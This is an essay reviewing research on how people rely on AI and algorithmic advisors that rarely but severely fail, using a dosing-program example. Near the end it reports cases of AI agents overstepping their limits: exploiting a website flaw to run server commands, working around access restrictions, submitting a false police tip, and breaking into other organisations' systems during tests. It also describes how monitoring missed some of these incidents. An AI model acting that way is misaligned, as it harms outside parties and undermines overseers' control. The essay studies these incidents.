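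These brief conference reports give no figures for the weights or for the size of the algorithm's errors, so they are evidence for the direction of the effect but not its strength. They do not overturn the 2015 results, because those participants had to choose a single source. But they are strong evidence against the idea that people generally discount an algorithm's advice after seeing it make mistakes. Logg and colleagues describe older work by Dijkstra that also counts against this idea. People agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system", a program meant to imitate a specialist, and continued to do so after seeing the program err.

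### Who the human is, and whose problem it is

Studies also differ in which people they compare with the algorithm. Most of the experiments by Logg and colleagues used ordinary people, whereas Reich and colleagues used doctors, psychologists and art curators. When participants knew nothing about either advisor's record, 73% chose the psychologist over the algorithm. They had seen no errors, so a harsh reaction to errors cannot explain this preference. People also give more weight to experts than to laypeople when no algorithm is involved, so some apparent aversion to algorithms may be respect for expertise.

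Who the human advisor is may matter more than the type of task. Reich and colleagues asked participants whether they would trust a human professional or an algorithm more, on a scale from 0 (the human) to 100 (the algorithm). The average was 34 for recommending medical treatment and 26 for predicting personality traits, so people were more wary of the algorithm on the more subjective task. Yet Logg and colleagues found that people favored an algorithm's advice even for predicting romantic attraction, a highly subjective task, when the human advice came from 48 strangers.

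The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* summarises a meta-analysis that separates bystanders, who judge advice without acting on it, from decision-makers, who have to decide whether to follow it. Bystanders rated advice from humans and AI about equally, but decision-makers generally preferred human advice. Their preference was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, likewise found no aversion to algorithms when participants only evaluated answers to economic questions.

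Participants in both the 2015 and 2019 papers made decisions, often with money at stake, so the distinction between bystanders and decision-makers cannot explain why the papers conflict. Personal relevance may be more important. Whether a song reaches number 12 or number 20 makes little difference to a participant's life, and a patient choosing a treatment may want a human advisor more than these participants did.

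Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 results from 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. They propose that people favour AI when they both think it is more capable than humans and see no need for advice tailored to the individual. In those cases, people favoured AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations, and in all others they favoured humans by 0.50. Advice on a drug dose could fall into either group. People may expect a program to calculate a dose well, but the right dose also depends on the patient's age, weight and kidney function, and someone with an unusual condition may doubt that the program has taken it into account.

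Qin and colleagues also found stronger algorithm appreciation when each participant met only one kind of advisor than when the same person compared both, which would help explain why studies that show each participant only one label tend to find appreciation. But people sometimes still favor the algorithm in a direct comparison. When Logg and colleagues let people choose whose advice to receive on the weight task, 75% chose the algorithm over another participant.

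People's stated views of algorithms are a poor guide to how they use algorithmic advice. In *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, Himmelstein and Budescu (2023) asked people to forecast geopolitical events and found that participants' preferences between human and algorithmic advice did not predict whether or how they used the advice. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle separated people's judgment of the advice from their judgment of its source, and found that AI advice was as persuasive as human advice. Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Automated Versus Human Agents*, a meta-analysis of 327 studies, that customers may be sceptical of robots, chatbots and algorithms but value their performance.

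### Using one AI advisor repeatedly

A pharmacist who uses a dosing program every day can accept or reject each recommendation, like the judge in a judge-advisor experiment, where algorithms usually do well. Two things work against the program. Her main alternative is her own judgment, and as an expert she may give any advisor less weight than a layperson would. She may also see hundreds of sound recommendations before a bad one, unlike someone who watches a model miss 15 times in a row.

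*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) comes closest to this situation. Participants managed flood protection for a city. In each of ten rounds, they predicted how high a river would rise, saw a forecast, revised their prediction and then learned the true level. They lost money for every centimetre of error. The first forecast was badly wrong, and anyone who followed it lost 30% of their starting funds. The other nine were good. All participants saw the same forecasts, but some read that an algorithm had made them and others that a human expert had.

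The researchers had expected the bad forecast to turn people against the algorithm more sharply than against the expert, but they found no detectable difference. Over the following rounds, the weight participants gave the algorithm's advice rose by about 0.28 more than the weight they gave the expert's. Judging by their ratings of its usefulness, participants had not expected more of the algorithm at the start, which may be why they did not react more harshly to its error. The high-expectations explanation predicts a harsher reaction only when people expect more of the algorithm than of the human.

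The experiment had only 87 participants after exclusions, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference right after the error. The evidence for the faster recovery is also fairly weak, because it reached statistical significance only when the researchers adjusted for participants' initial expectations. Participants also saw the advisor's average error over 34 earlier periods, which may have persuaded them that the bad forecast was an exception.

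In this experiment, the failure came first, but in practice an advisor that rarely fails will usually have built up a good record before its first serious error. That record should soften people's reaction to the error, but if the advisor is an AI, it may also make them more likely to follow the bad advice. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues studied, a perfect record made an AI advisor much more persuasive but hardly helped a human one.

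Algorithm aversion seems more likely when a hospital is deciding whether to keep the program at all. After a fatal overdose, the managers may have to choose between the program and their own pharmacists. People in the 2015 studies faced a similar choice, but here the alternative is experts, and the error caused a death rather than the loss of a dollar. The managers might abandon the program even if it makes fewer fatal errors than their staff do. Pharmacists at other hospitals, who can still overrule the same program, might keep following its recommendations much as before.

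## Recognising the bad advice when it comes

A pharmacist can trust a dosing program as much as its record deserves and still send a patient a fatal dose. Suppose she knows that the program recommends two overdoses in every 100 cases, so she rejects two recommendations in 100. If she picks them at random, she has only a 4% chance of stopping at least one of the overdoses. To do better, she has to recognise which recommendations are wrong. Whether she can depends on how closely she looks and on whether the program gives any sign that a recommendation is wrong.

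### Watching a system that nearly always works

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Forty people took part in their two experiments. In the main one, participants steered, managed fuel and watched engine gauges in a simple flight simulator. An automatic system corrected faults on the gauges, and participants had to step in when it missed one. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others.

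After about 20 minutes, people whose system had constant reliability caught 33% of its failures, compared with 82% for people whose system varied. When watching the gauges was the only task, people caught failures very efficiently whether or not reliability varied. People with the constant system were able to see the failures, but once the system seemed steady, they gave their attention to the tasks they still had to do themselves. A pharmacist who answers the phone while she approves prescriptions is in a similar position.

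People can become less alert even when they have nothing else to do. In *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, participants sat in a simulated self-driving car for 40 minutes and only had to watch the road for hazards. They detected far fewer hazards as the drive went on, and reacted more slowly to those they did detect.

The failures in the 1993 experiments were also fairly common, since even at its best the system missed about one fault in eight. For better evidence about rarity, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked people to look for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up sooner when they seldom found anything. A pharmacist checking hundreds of sound prescriptions for an overdose may do the same, although a dose on a screen is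 easier to find than a tool in a cluttered image.

### The first wrong diagnosis

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) examines what happens when an aid fails for the first time after a good record. In the first experiment, 56 engineering students supervised a space capsule's simulated life-support system. When a fault occurred, most of the students received an automatic diagnosis. They could check it by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs, which each stayed visible for ten seconds. For most faults, checking the diagnosis required two to four of these readings.

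The aid was right every time until the end of the session, when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Of the roughly 40 students who had an aid, 18 followed the wrong diagnosis. Among students who faced the same fault without an aid, 93% diagnosed it correctly. The aid had improved students' performance until then, but it made them much worse at diagnosing this fault.

Of the 18 students who followed the diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Only the other seven had stopped checking. Students who rejected the diagnosis spent longer on each reading than they had on earlier faults, presumably because the readings didn't fit, while those who followed it spent no longer than usual. Manzey and colleagues compare this to inattentional blindness, in which people look straight at something and fail to notice it.

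They examined this further in a second experiment, which they had first described in a conference paper (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation*, 2010). It involved 88 new students, who first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand and then had to pass a test. The researchers warned them that the aid was not perfect and told them to check every diagnosis. The aid then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a wrong one. Half the students had also seen it fail once at the very start. These are the numbers who followed the final wrong diagnosis:

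| Correct diagnoses before the wrong one | No earlier failure | One earlier failure |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both groups | 20% | 5% |

One in five students who were warned still followed the wrong diagnosis, but almost none did after seeing a single failure. A longer record of correct diagnoses did not make students more likely to follow the wrong one. However, the experiment had only 22 students in each group, so it could have missed such an effect, and 20 correct diagnoses are few compared with the record of a program that a pharmacist has used for months.

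This time, the researchers questioned students immediately after the wrong diagnosis about what they had seen. Of the 11 who followed it, six had skipped necessary readings. Four had opened all of them but seemed not to have taken in what they showed. The last one apparently noticed that the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis but accepted it anyway.

Students who had seen an early failure trusted the aid less for the rest of the session. They also checked more, opening 97% of the necessary readings on later faults, compared with 92% for the other students. Lower trust alone could explain why fewer of them followed the wrong diagnosis, since a student who rejected all advice would never follow bad advice. But the extra checking suggests that the early failure also made them better at telling bad advice from good. Hospitals could try the same thing by deliberately including a few overdose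 recommendations when they train pharmacists to use a dosing program.

Professional experience does not remove the problem. A review from the US research organisation MITRE (2021) describes experiments by Riley in which a third of pilots kept using an automated system throughout its failure. Another review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that both experts and novices become complacent, that simple practice does not correct this, and that neither training nor instructions can prevent people from following wrong automated advice. This is compatible with the finding that an early failure reduced errors without eliminating them. Practice with a reliable system may also include no failures, and then it mostly teaches people that checking is unnecessary.

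An advisor's first failure can also be an omission. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish incorrect advice from missing advice. A pharmacist can question a program's recommendation of ten times the right dose, but if the program fails to flag a dangerous drug interaction, she has to notice that a warning is missing.

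### When missing failures is sensible

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. If a system hardly ever fails, it makes sense to check it less often, as the checking rule described earlier implies, and anyone who does so will miss some failures.

Even a fully attentive judge should catch a smaller share of failures as they become rarer. Suppose every recommendation arouses some suspicion in the pharmacist. The amount follows a bell curve, and overdoses arouse two standard deviations more than sound doses on average. She investigates whenever her suspicion passes a certain threshold. If missing an overdose is 100 times as bad as investigating a sound dose, the best threshold has these results:

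| Share of recommendations that are overdoses | Overdoses she investigates | Sound doses she investigates |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99% | 58% |
| 2% | 91% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 44% | 1.6% |

She is equally good at telling overdoses from sound doses in every row, and only her threshold changes. In the last row she misses more than half of the overdoses, which is right given how much worse a missed overdose is assumed to be than a needless investigation. If missing an overdose were 10,000 times as bad, she should investigate 98% of the overdoses and 56% of the sound doses, even when overdoses make up 0.1% of cases. A low detection rate is therefore evidence of complacency only if the failures are serious enough to justify more checking.

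Comparing what people check with what they need to check can distinguish complacency from efficient checking. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, students gradually stopped opening readings that were useful but not essential, but continued to open more than 90% of the essential ones. They had learned to check efficiently, although a researcher who counted every unopened reading would have called them complacent. They were less thorough with the most complex faults, which they could confirm only by intervening in the system as well as reading it. Students with the most highly automated aid often skipped the intervention.

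In the 1993 experiments, the systems with constant and varying reliability failed about equally often overall, so the rarity of failures cannot explain why people caught 33% of them with the constant system and 82% with the varying one. Varying reliability does give people some reason to watch more closely, but people with the constant system missed failures they could easily have caught.

The students who opened every reading and still followed the wrong diagnosis are the hardest to defend as efficient, because they had already done most of the work of checking. If a hospital requires pharmacists to tick a box confirming that they have checked each dose, they may likewise do most of that work and still miss a wrong dose.

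### Confidence that falls when the advice is bad

An attentive judge still needs something to notice. If an advisor says how confident it is, the judge can concentrate on the cases where it is unsure. Researchers call an advisor's confidence calibrated if it matches the advisor's accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Calibration is not enough, though. Here are three programs that each recommend two overdoses in 100 cases, and a pharmacist who has time to check ten recommendations thoroughly:

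| Program | Stated confidence | Where the overdoses are | Overdoses she stops by checking the ten least confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% every time | Anywhere | 0.2 on average, since she has to pick ten at random |
| B | 80% in ten cases, 100% in the rest | Both among the ten | 2 |
| C | 80% in ten cases, 100% in the rest | Both among the other 90 | 0 |

Programs A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but only B helps her find the overdoses. C is worse than no signal because it leads her to check ten sound recommendations and feel reassured about the two that could kill a patient.

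People can use an informative confidence signal like B's to recognise bad advice. In the betting experiments by Dhuliawala and colleagues, participants used the AI's confidence to tell most of its right answers from its wrong ones, until the AI began to make confident mistakes.

A very reliable advisor makes so few errors that it is difficult to find out whether its confidence is informative. The pharmacist would need to see quite a few overdoses to learn whether the program tends to be unsure about them. A supplier that has tested the program on many thousands of cases could tell her how many of its errors came with high confidence, which would be much more useful than its overall accuracy.

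### Guessing and admitting ignorance

The clearest warning an advisor can give is to say that it doesn't know. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, takes the factual questions that a model fails to answer correctly and calculates how often the model guessed instead of admitting it didn't know. The firm calls this the hallucination rate.

A hallucination rate of 60% would mean that a model gives wrong answers to 60% of the questions it can't answer correctly, not that 60% of all its answers are wrong. Suppose two models can each answer 90 questions out of 100 correctly. On the other ten, the first gives six wrong answers and declines to answer four times, so its hallucination rate is 60%. The second gives one wrong answer and declines nine times, so its rate is 10%. When the first model gives an answer, it is right 94% of the time, compared with 99% for the second.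 Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so the model with the lowest hallucination rate is not necessarily right most often.

When a model answers "I don't know", users can see that they should look elsewhere, which helps them tell good advice from bad without any effort. But the remaining wrong answers look like all the others, and users who are used to warnings may check them less. The test also covers only factual questions. A model that readily answers "I don't know" when asked about an unfamiliar drug may still misplace a decimal point when calculating a dose.

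### Flaws in an explanation

AI assistants often explain their answers step by step, which gives the judge more to check. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested whether people notice flaws in such explanations. Each of their 800 participants in the United States saw a picture and a short description of an everyday situation, followed by an AI's reasoning about whether the behaviour was morally acceptable and its verdict.

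The researchers left some of the explanations intact. In others they removed an important step (an omission), made one step contradict another, or added a detail that appeared in neither the picture nor the text (a hallucination). They also varied whether the verdict agreed with the consensus of people who had judged the situation earlier. These are the shares of participants who said that the reasoning contained an error:

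| Reasoning | Verdict agreed with the consensus | Verdict went against it |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 51% | 78% |

People were readier to object when they disliked the verdict, but not clearly better at telling flawed reasoning from sound. They reported far more errors in both. The gap between how often they reported errors in flawed reasoning and in sound reasoning hardly changed. For contradictions, it was 51 percentage points with an agreeable verdict and 55 with a disagreeable one, and for omissions it fell from 27 to 21.

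Omissions were the hardest flaw to spot, and people often relied on the model when they missed one. Park and colleagues counted the cases in which a participant reported no error and rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more out of 7. This happened in 35–42% of cases with an omission, depending on the verdict, and in 9–12% of those with a hallucination. Elsewhere the paper gives overall figures of 27.5% and 13.0%, which are inconsistent with those ranges. On either set of figures, it happened at least twice as often with omissions as with hallucinations.

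A reader can catch a hallucination by comparing the explanation with the picture, but an omission leaves nothing to compare. An explanation for a drug dose may read well even if it never mentions the patient's failing kidneys. Some participants may have noticed a missing step and thought it too obvious to state, which would make the omissions less worrying than they seem. The study also concerned moral judgments, and participants gave ratings instead of making decisions with consequences.

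Park and colleagues also varied the tone of the explanations by inserting words such as "definitely" or "perhaps". 41% of participants noticed flawed reasoning when it sounded confident, compared with 47% when it sounded neutral and 50% when it sounded hesitant. A confident tone made people less likely to report errors, but their trust in the model hardly changed, so a survey about trust would have missed the effect. These figures cover only flawed reasoning, so part of the drop could be a general reluctance to object to anything that sounds certain.

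A second AI system could check the explanation instead. When Park and colleagues asked an AI checker whether the reasoning contained an error, it caught 31% of omissions and wrongly flagged 20% of sound explanations. When they gave it definitions of the three flaws, it caught 79% of omissions and still flagged only 20% of sound explanations, so it had become better at telling flawed explanations from sound ones. When they then told it to look specifically for missing premises, it caught 90%, but it also flagged half of the sound explanations and became worse at finding the other flaws. The extra instruction had mostly lowered its threshold for flagging an explanation.

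A pharmacist might also do better with a list of things that a dosing explanation should mention, although Park and colleagues did not test this with people. Somebody would have to know in advance which kinds of error to put on the list, and a rare failure may be one that nobody expected.

### Disclosing the system's limits

Developers can also tell users about a system's weaknesses before they start using it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested this with 418 UK adults and a system that looks for skin cancer in photographs. For each of 15 photographs, participants saw scores for how likely the mark was to be melanoma and how reliable that prediction was, along with a map of the areas that had influenced it. They then rated their trust in the prediction and estimated its accuracy. The 10% of participants with the best accuracy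 estimates earned a £1.50 bonus.

Participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples. Three others showed high-confidence predictions, low-confidence predictions, or one of each. The last showed one of each and explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could change the prediction a lot, even though the skin was the same.

Examples alone made no difference to trust. Explaining the limitation changed people's ratings of individual predictions compared with the introduction that had no examples, but inconsistently. Ventura and colleagues compared the ratings with six measures of the system's performance, and the explanation affected how closely trust matched performance on only three of them. After they adjusted for existing differences between the groups, the explanation had no lasting effect on a questionnaire about trust in the system as a whole.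 Which 15 photographs a participant saw mattered more than the introduction.

Participants' trust also did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, perhaps because they never found out which predictions were right.

At best, disclosing the limitation changed overall trust. Ventura and colleagues compared people's ratings with the system's average performance, so their results do not show whether people trusted its right predictions more than its wrong ones. They also did not measure whether anyone acted on a prediction.

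This disclosure probably could not have done much to help people tell good advice from bad. It told them that the system was fragile, but someone looking at a single photograph cannot tell whether a slight rotation would have changed the result. A more useful disclosure would describe something the user can see. If a supplier says that its program is unreliable for patients with kidney disease, the pharmacist knows which recommendations to check. With only a general warning that the program sometimes makes serious mistakes, she can check all of them a little more or trust them all a little less.

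Another remedy is to make people commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. Ventura and colleagues cite earlier research in which this reduced over-reliance, and they note that it can also improve how well the person and machine perform together. Committing first can improve discrimination because it lets the judge apply the gap test described earlier. The drawback is that a pharmacist, for example, would have to do the calculation that the program was supposed to do for her.

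### Systems that sometimes withhold advice

Some developers are designing AI systems that withhold advice when it is likely to be wrong. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react to such a system. Their 455 participants made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement. Each decision had four or five options, two of which were good. Participants chose an option, saw the AI's advice, and could then change their choice. They never learned whether they had chosen well.

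For one group, the AI gave advice every time. The other group read that the AI would give a recommendation when it judged that its input would be beneficial. In fact, it withheld advice on two decisions chosen at random and displayed the message "No advice available." On the last two decisions, both groups received a recommendation for a good option that they had not chosen. These are the shares who switched to it:

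| Participants | AI always advised | AI sometimes withheld advice |
|---|---|---|
| Rated themselves as financially expert (top 30%) | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

Self-rated experts were more willing to take advice when the AI sometimes withheld it. Other participants were less willing, but that drop could easily be due to chance. Experts in both groups accepted corrections of their mistakes at similar rates before the AI began withholding advice. Afterwards, acceptance fell from 57% to 41% among experts who received advice every time, while it held up among those who did not. Wolczynski and colleagues therefore think that withholding advice prevented experts from growing tired of it.

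The experts also reported less mental effort when the AI sometimes withheld advice. But Wolczynski and colleagues estimated that this explained only about 2 percentage points of the difference in acceptance, so most of the effect has some other cause. The group that always got advice also received extra recommendations to switch from one good option to another, which may have seemed pointless. The researchers found no sign that these disagreements drove the result.

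This experiment shows a change in overall reliance. All the advice was sound, so participants had no bad recommendations to recognise, and the AI withheld advice at random, so they could infer nothing from its absence. The results hint that the experts accepted more advice mainly when their first answers were poor, and their final answers were more often good. But that would involve recognising their own mistakes, not the advisor's. If the AI had recommended a terrible investment on the last decision, the same willingness to listen might have led more of them to accept it.

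Withholding advice can prevent severe errors only if the system withholds it in the right cases. Suppose the dosing program gives no recommendation in five cases out of 100. If it picks them at random, it will still recommend 1.9 of the two overdoses on average, and its remaining recommendations will be wrong as often as before. If it picks the five cases where its confidence is lowest, and both overdoses are among them, all 95 remaining recommendations will be safe. The pharmacist would see five blank screens either way, so she could not tell from them which program she had.

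## What this predicts about AI systems with rare severe failures

Together, the experiments suggest how people will treat an AI system that works well for months and then fails badly, though few of them lasted longer than a few hours and the errors in them rarely hurt anyone. Records of AI in use fit some of these predictions but are a poor test of them, mainly because they include the number of failures but not how often people used the systems.

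### Five predictions

| Prediction | Finding behind it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| People rely on the system heavily from the start, and more as it keeps working | An AI assistant with no record persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it, and a perfect record probably added to that | New users accept as much advice as experienced ones |
| Most users never meet a severe failure, and act as if there were none | If a system fails once in 1,000 uses, 82% of people see no failure in 200 uses | People who have never seen a failure check as often as people who have |
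| People check less well as the system gets more reliable | People searching luggage images missed 7% of tools when half the images had one, and 30% when one in 100 did | People catch the same share of failures after the system improves |
| Frequent small errors reduce use more than rare grave ones | Each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before | People drop a system with one disaster sooner than a system with daily slips |
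| A failure that people see or hear about reduces reliance sharply, but the effect may fade | People returned to a forecaster after one bad flood forecast, though they stayed wary after five confident mistakes in a row | Reliance doesn't fall, or is still just as low many months later |

The prediction that most users will never encounter a severe failure follows mostly from arithmetic, and it holds as long as failures affect users independently. The prediction about small and grave errors is the least certain, because it extrapolates from tasks such as guessing the number of petals on a flower.

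If people check less well as a system improves, they lose part of the improvement. Suppose a dosing program recommends an overdose once in 100 cases, and pharmacists catch 82% of these errors. About 18 patients in 10,000 receive an overdose. A new version makes this mistake once in 1,000 cases, but pharmacists now catch only 33%, so about 7 patients in 10,000 receive one. The program's error rate has fallen by a factor of ten, but the rate at which patients receive overdoses has fallen by a factor of less than three. If hospitals then use the new version three times as often, the total number of overdoses goes up. The catch rates in this example come from the 1993 flight simulator study and are used only as an illustration.

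### Abandonment or drift

Research on algorithm aversion suggests that people will abandon a system after seeing it make one mistake, while research on rare events suggests that they will gradually come to trust it too much. Both can happen, because users differ in what they have seen and what they have to decide.

One mistake damages confidence in a new program much more than in one with a long good record. A system that seldom fails will usually have built up such a record before its first severe failure, which makes drift more likely than abandonment. Abandonment becomes more likely if the failure comes in the first week or if several failures come close together.

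People turned against algorithms mainly when they faced an all-or-nothing choice. We should therefore expect a hospital board to abandon an AI system when deciding whether to renew its contract, while pharmacists deciding whether to check the next prescription gradually change how much they rely on it.

Abandonment and drift can also hide each other. Suppose 10,000 pharmacists each use a program 200 times, and it fails once in 1,000 cases. About 1,800 of them meet at least one failure. If half of those stop using the program, total use falls by only 9%, and a manager who tracks only total use may conclude that little has changed. But nine in ten of the remaining users have never seen the program fail.

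### Invented cases in court filings

Lawyers cite earlier cases to support their arguments, and language models sometimes invent such cases, with plausible names and quotations. Court records show how people have behaved since this severe error became well known. Looking up a case is quick, while citing a fake one can lead to a fine or a lost argument, so a lawyer following the checking rule would look up every citation.

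In June 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for a brief that cited cases invented by ChatGPT. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) calls this the first high-profile instance of the problem. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) recalls suspecting at the time that the story would spread widely and help keep lawyers from making similar mistakes.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of legal decisions about invented material from AI. It includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, and a few in which AI use was only alleged. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* gives an early total, and Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) gives a later one:

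| Date | Decisions in the database |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 129 |
| December 2025 | 712 |
| May 2026 | 1,398 |
| November 2026 | 2,334 |

About 90% of the 712 decisions date from 2025, so most of the growth came at least 18 months after the New York case. The problem persisted despite the publicity and, as Pfefferkorn notes in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, despite court orders about AI, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

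These totals cannot show whether the publicity made lawyers more careful for a while, because they do not include the number of briefs written with AI. If ten times as many briefs used AI and each was half as likely to contain a fake case, the number of briefs with fake cases would still grow fivefold.

Some of the people in the database may never have heard of the New York case. UNC Law Library reports that in June 2026, about 60% of the US cases involved people representing themselves and 40% involved lawyers. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, reports that 64% of the UK entries involved people representing themselves and 18% involved lawyers, with the rest mixed or unclear. Lee warns that these figures do not show which group makes more errors, because that would require knowing how many people in each group filed documents and used AI.

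The lawyers are better evidence of over-reliance because they had the training and the professional duty to check. Even judges appear in the database. In May 2026, the Supreme Court of Georgia threw out a trial court's order in a case where Charlotin attributes invented citations to both a prosecutor and a judge.

However, these errors were not always rare. A 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues, cited by UNC Law Library, found that AI tools built for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17–33%. The court record therefore better supports the claim that people fail to check systems that often make errors than the claim that rare errors make people careless.

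It also fits poorly with the idea that frequent errors drive people away. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms said in 2026 that they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. But that figure doesn't measure how much they relied on it. Someone who used AI once to tidy up an email counts the same as someone who drafts whole briefs with it.

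Poor feedback may help explain why errors did not put people off. A lawyer who cites an invented case learns nothing from the mistake unless somebody notices it. If the opponent and the judge both miss it, the filing looks like another success. UNC Law Library observes that the known incidents are only those in which someone got caught and the court reported it.

The number of cases has recently begun to fall. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 462 for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better AI models and tools. If that is right, the improvements outweighed both growing use and any decline in checking.

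Courts may also have found the problem less worth writing about, or lawyers may have become more careful. In May 2026, for example, Florida's Supreme Court began requiring filers to verify in their filings that the authorities they cite exist. The recent figures are probably incomplete as well. The December 2025 total and the four quarterly figures add up to 2,102, which is 232 short of the November total, presumably because Charlotin has kept finding older decisions. He may later find more from 2026 too.

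Even a real decline in fake cases would not prove that other errors in briefs have declined as much. UNC Law Library distinguishes invented cases from trickier errors, such as misstating what a real case decided. A lawyer can confirm that a case exists by looking up the citation, but has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument. If better models make fewer of the errors that a quick check catches, a larger share of the remaining errors will be ones it misses.

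### Logged incidents

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* looks beyond law to 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, a collection of harms and near-misses involving AI. Three language models were used to classify whether each report involved people relying on AI without adequate checking, and all three classified 147 reports, or 11%, that way. The number of such incidents has grown as AI has spread, and their share of all reported incidents has been sustained.

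The labels are rough. One of the researchers classified 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' answers, and agreed with them on 78. By the researcher's classifications, three in ten of the incidents the models labelled as over-reliance were something else, and the models missed about as many real cases of it. The sample also supposedly contained 50 incidents with the over-reliance label, but the results count only 37. The researchers consider the labels good enough to describe trends, but not to support stronger claims about rates.

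Such a database will also tend to miss under-reliance. If a doctor rejects good advice from an AI system and the patient suffers, people will probably see it as an ordinary medical mistake. The reports also do not include how often people use AI, so a rise in incidents may mean that people have become careless or simply that more people use AI.

The researchers acknowledge that evidence of over-reliance on language models is limited and that the known harms are often isolated cases. They attribute this partly to a lack of good measures, and propose tracking how often people verify an AI's output and running controlled studies with planted errors. A hospital could do both by hiding a few known overdoses among a program's recommendations each month, stopping them before they reach a patient, and recording how many the pharmacists catch as the program improves.

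The same method would work for AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only recommending answers. Users rely on an agent when they let it act without review. If experienced users approve more of an agent's actions without looking, they may have become complacent, or they may have learned which actions are safe. Planting a few harmful actions among those that need approval would help distinguish these explanations.

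### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which agents running its Claude models did things on real websites that nobody had intended. In some cases, Claude used a flaw in a website's software to run commands on the site's server. In others, it submitted sensitive forms or worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

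One of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip claiming to recall seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions told Claude never to log in, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

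The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about it until Anthropic told them in October, 81 days after Claude sent it. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Until someone discovered the tip, anyone who judged the model by its known failures would have counted this run as harmless. Such delays are harmful when people use a system heavily. If a group of hospitals gets 500 recommendations a day from a dosing program and takes 81 days to learn of a failure, it will receive about 40,000 more recommendations in the meantime. If the program fails once in 1,000 cases, about 40 of those will be wrong.

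Even a deliberate search can miss a rare failure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic found three by scanning about 141,000 transcripts of what the models did. The scan missed some relevant transcripts, and the company did not discover the fourth incident, which happened in January, until August. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe.

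The number of uses is also not enough to judge the risk. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, but many of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything. The first scan covered tests in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access, and the rate there was three in 141,000, or one in 47,000.

All four incidents also had a common cause. They happened in tests built by the same partner, in which Claude was told that it was in a simulation without internet access, although a configuration error had connected it. The chance of such a failure therefore depends heavily on how often similar situations arise. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. But when the company edited a transcript to make it clearer that the systems were real, another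 model, Claude Mythos 5, still attacked them.

After the unintended actions on websites, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. This resembles the sharp but temporary reaction we would expect from an organisation making a single decision about all its uses. It is weak evidence of how ordinary users reacted, since they neither ran these tests nor saw the failures. To find out whether the news affected them, we would need to compare how often they let Claude act unchecked before and after 9 October.

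### When the model changes

A pharmacist's experience with a dosing program is experience with a particular version. Suppose she is 99% sure that her program is good, and the supplier then installs an update that has a 5% chance of turning a good program into a poor one. She should now be 94% sure. If the program makes a mistake immediately afterwards, her confidence should fall to

(0.94 × 0.02) / (0.94 × 0.02 + 0.06 × 0.30) = 0.51

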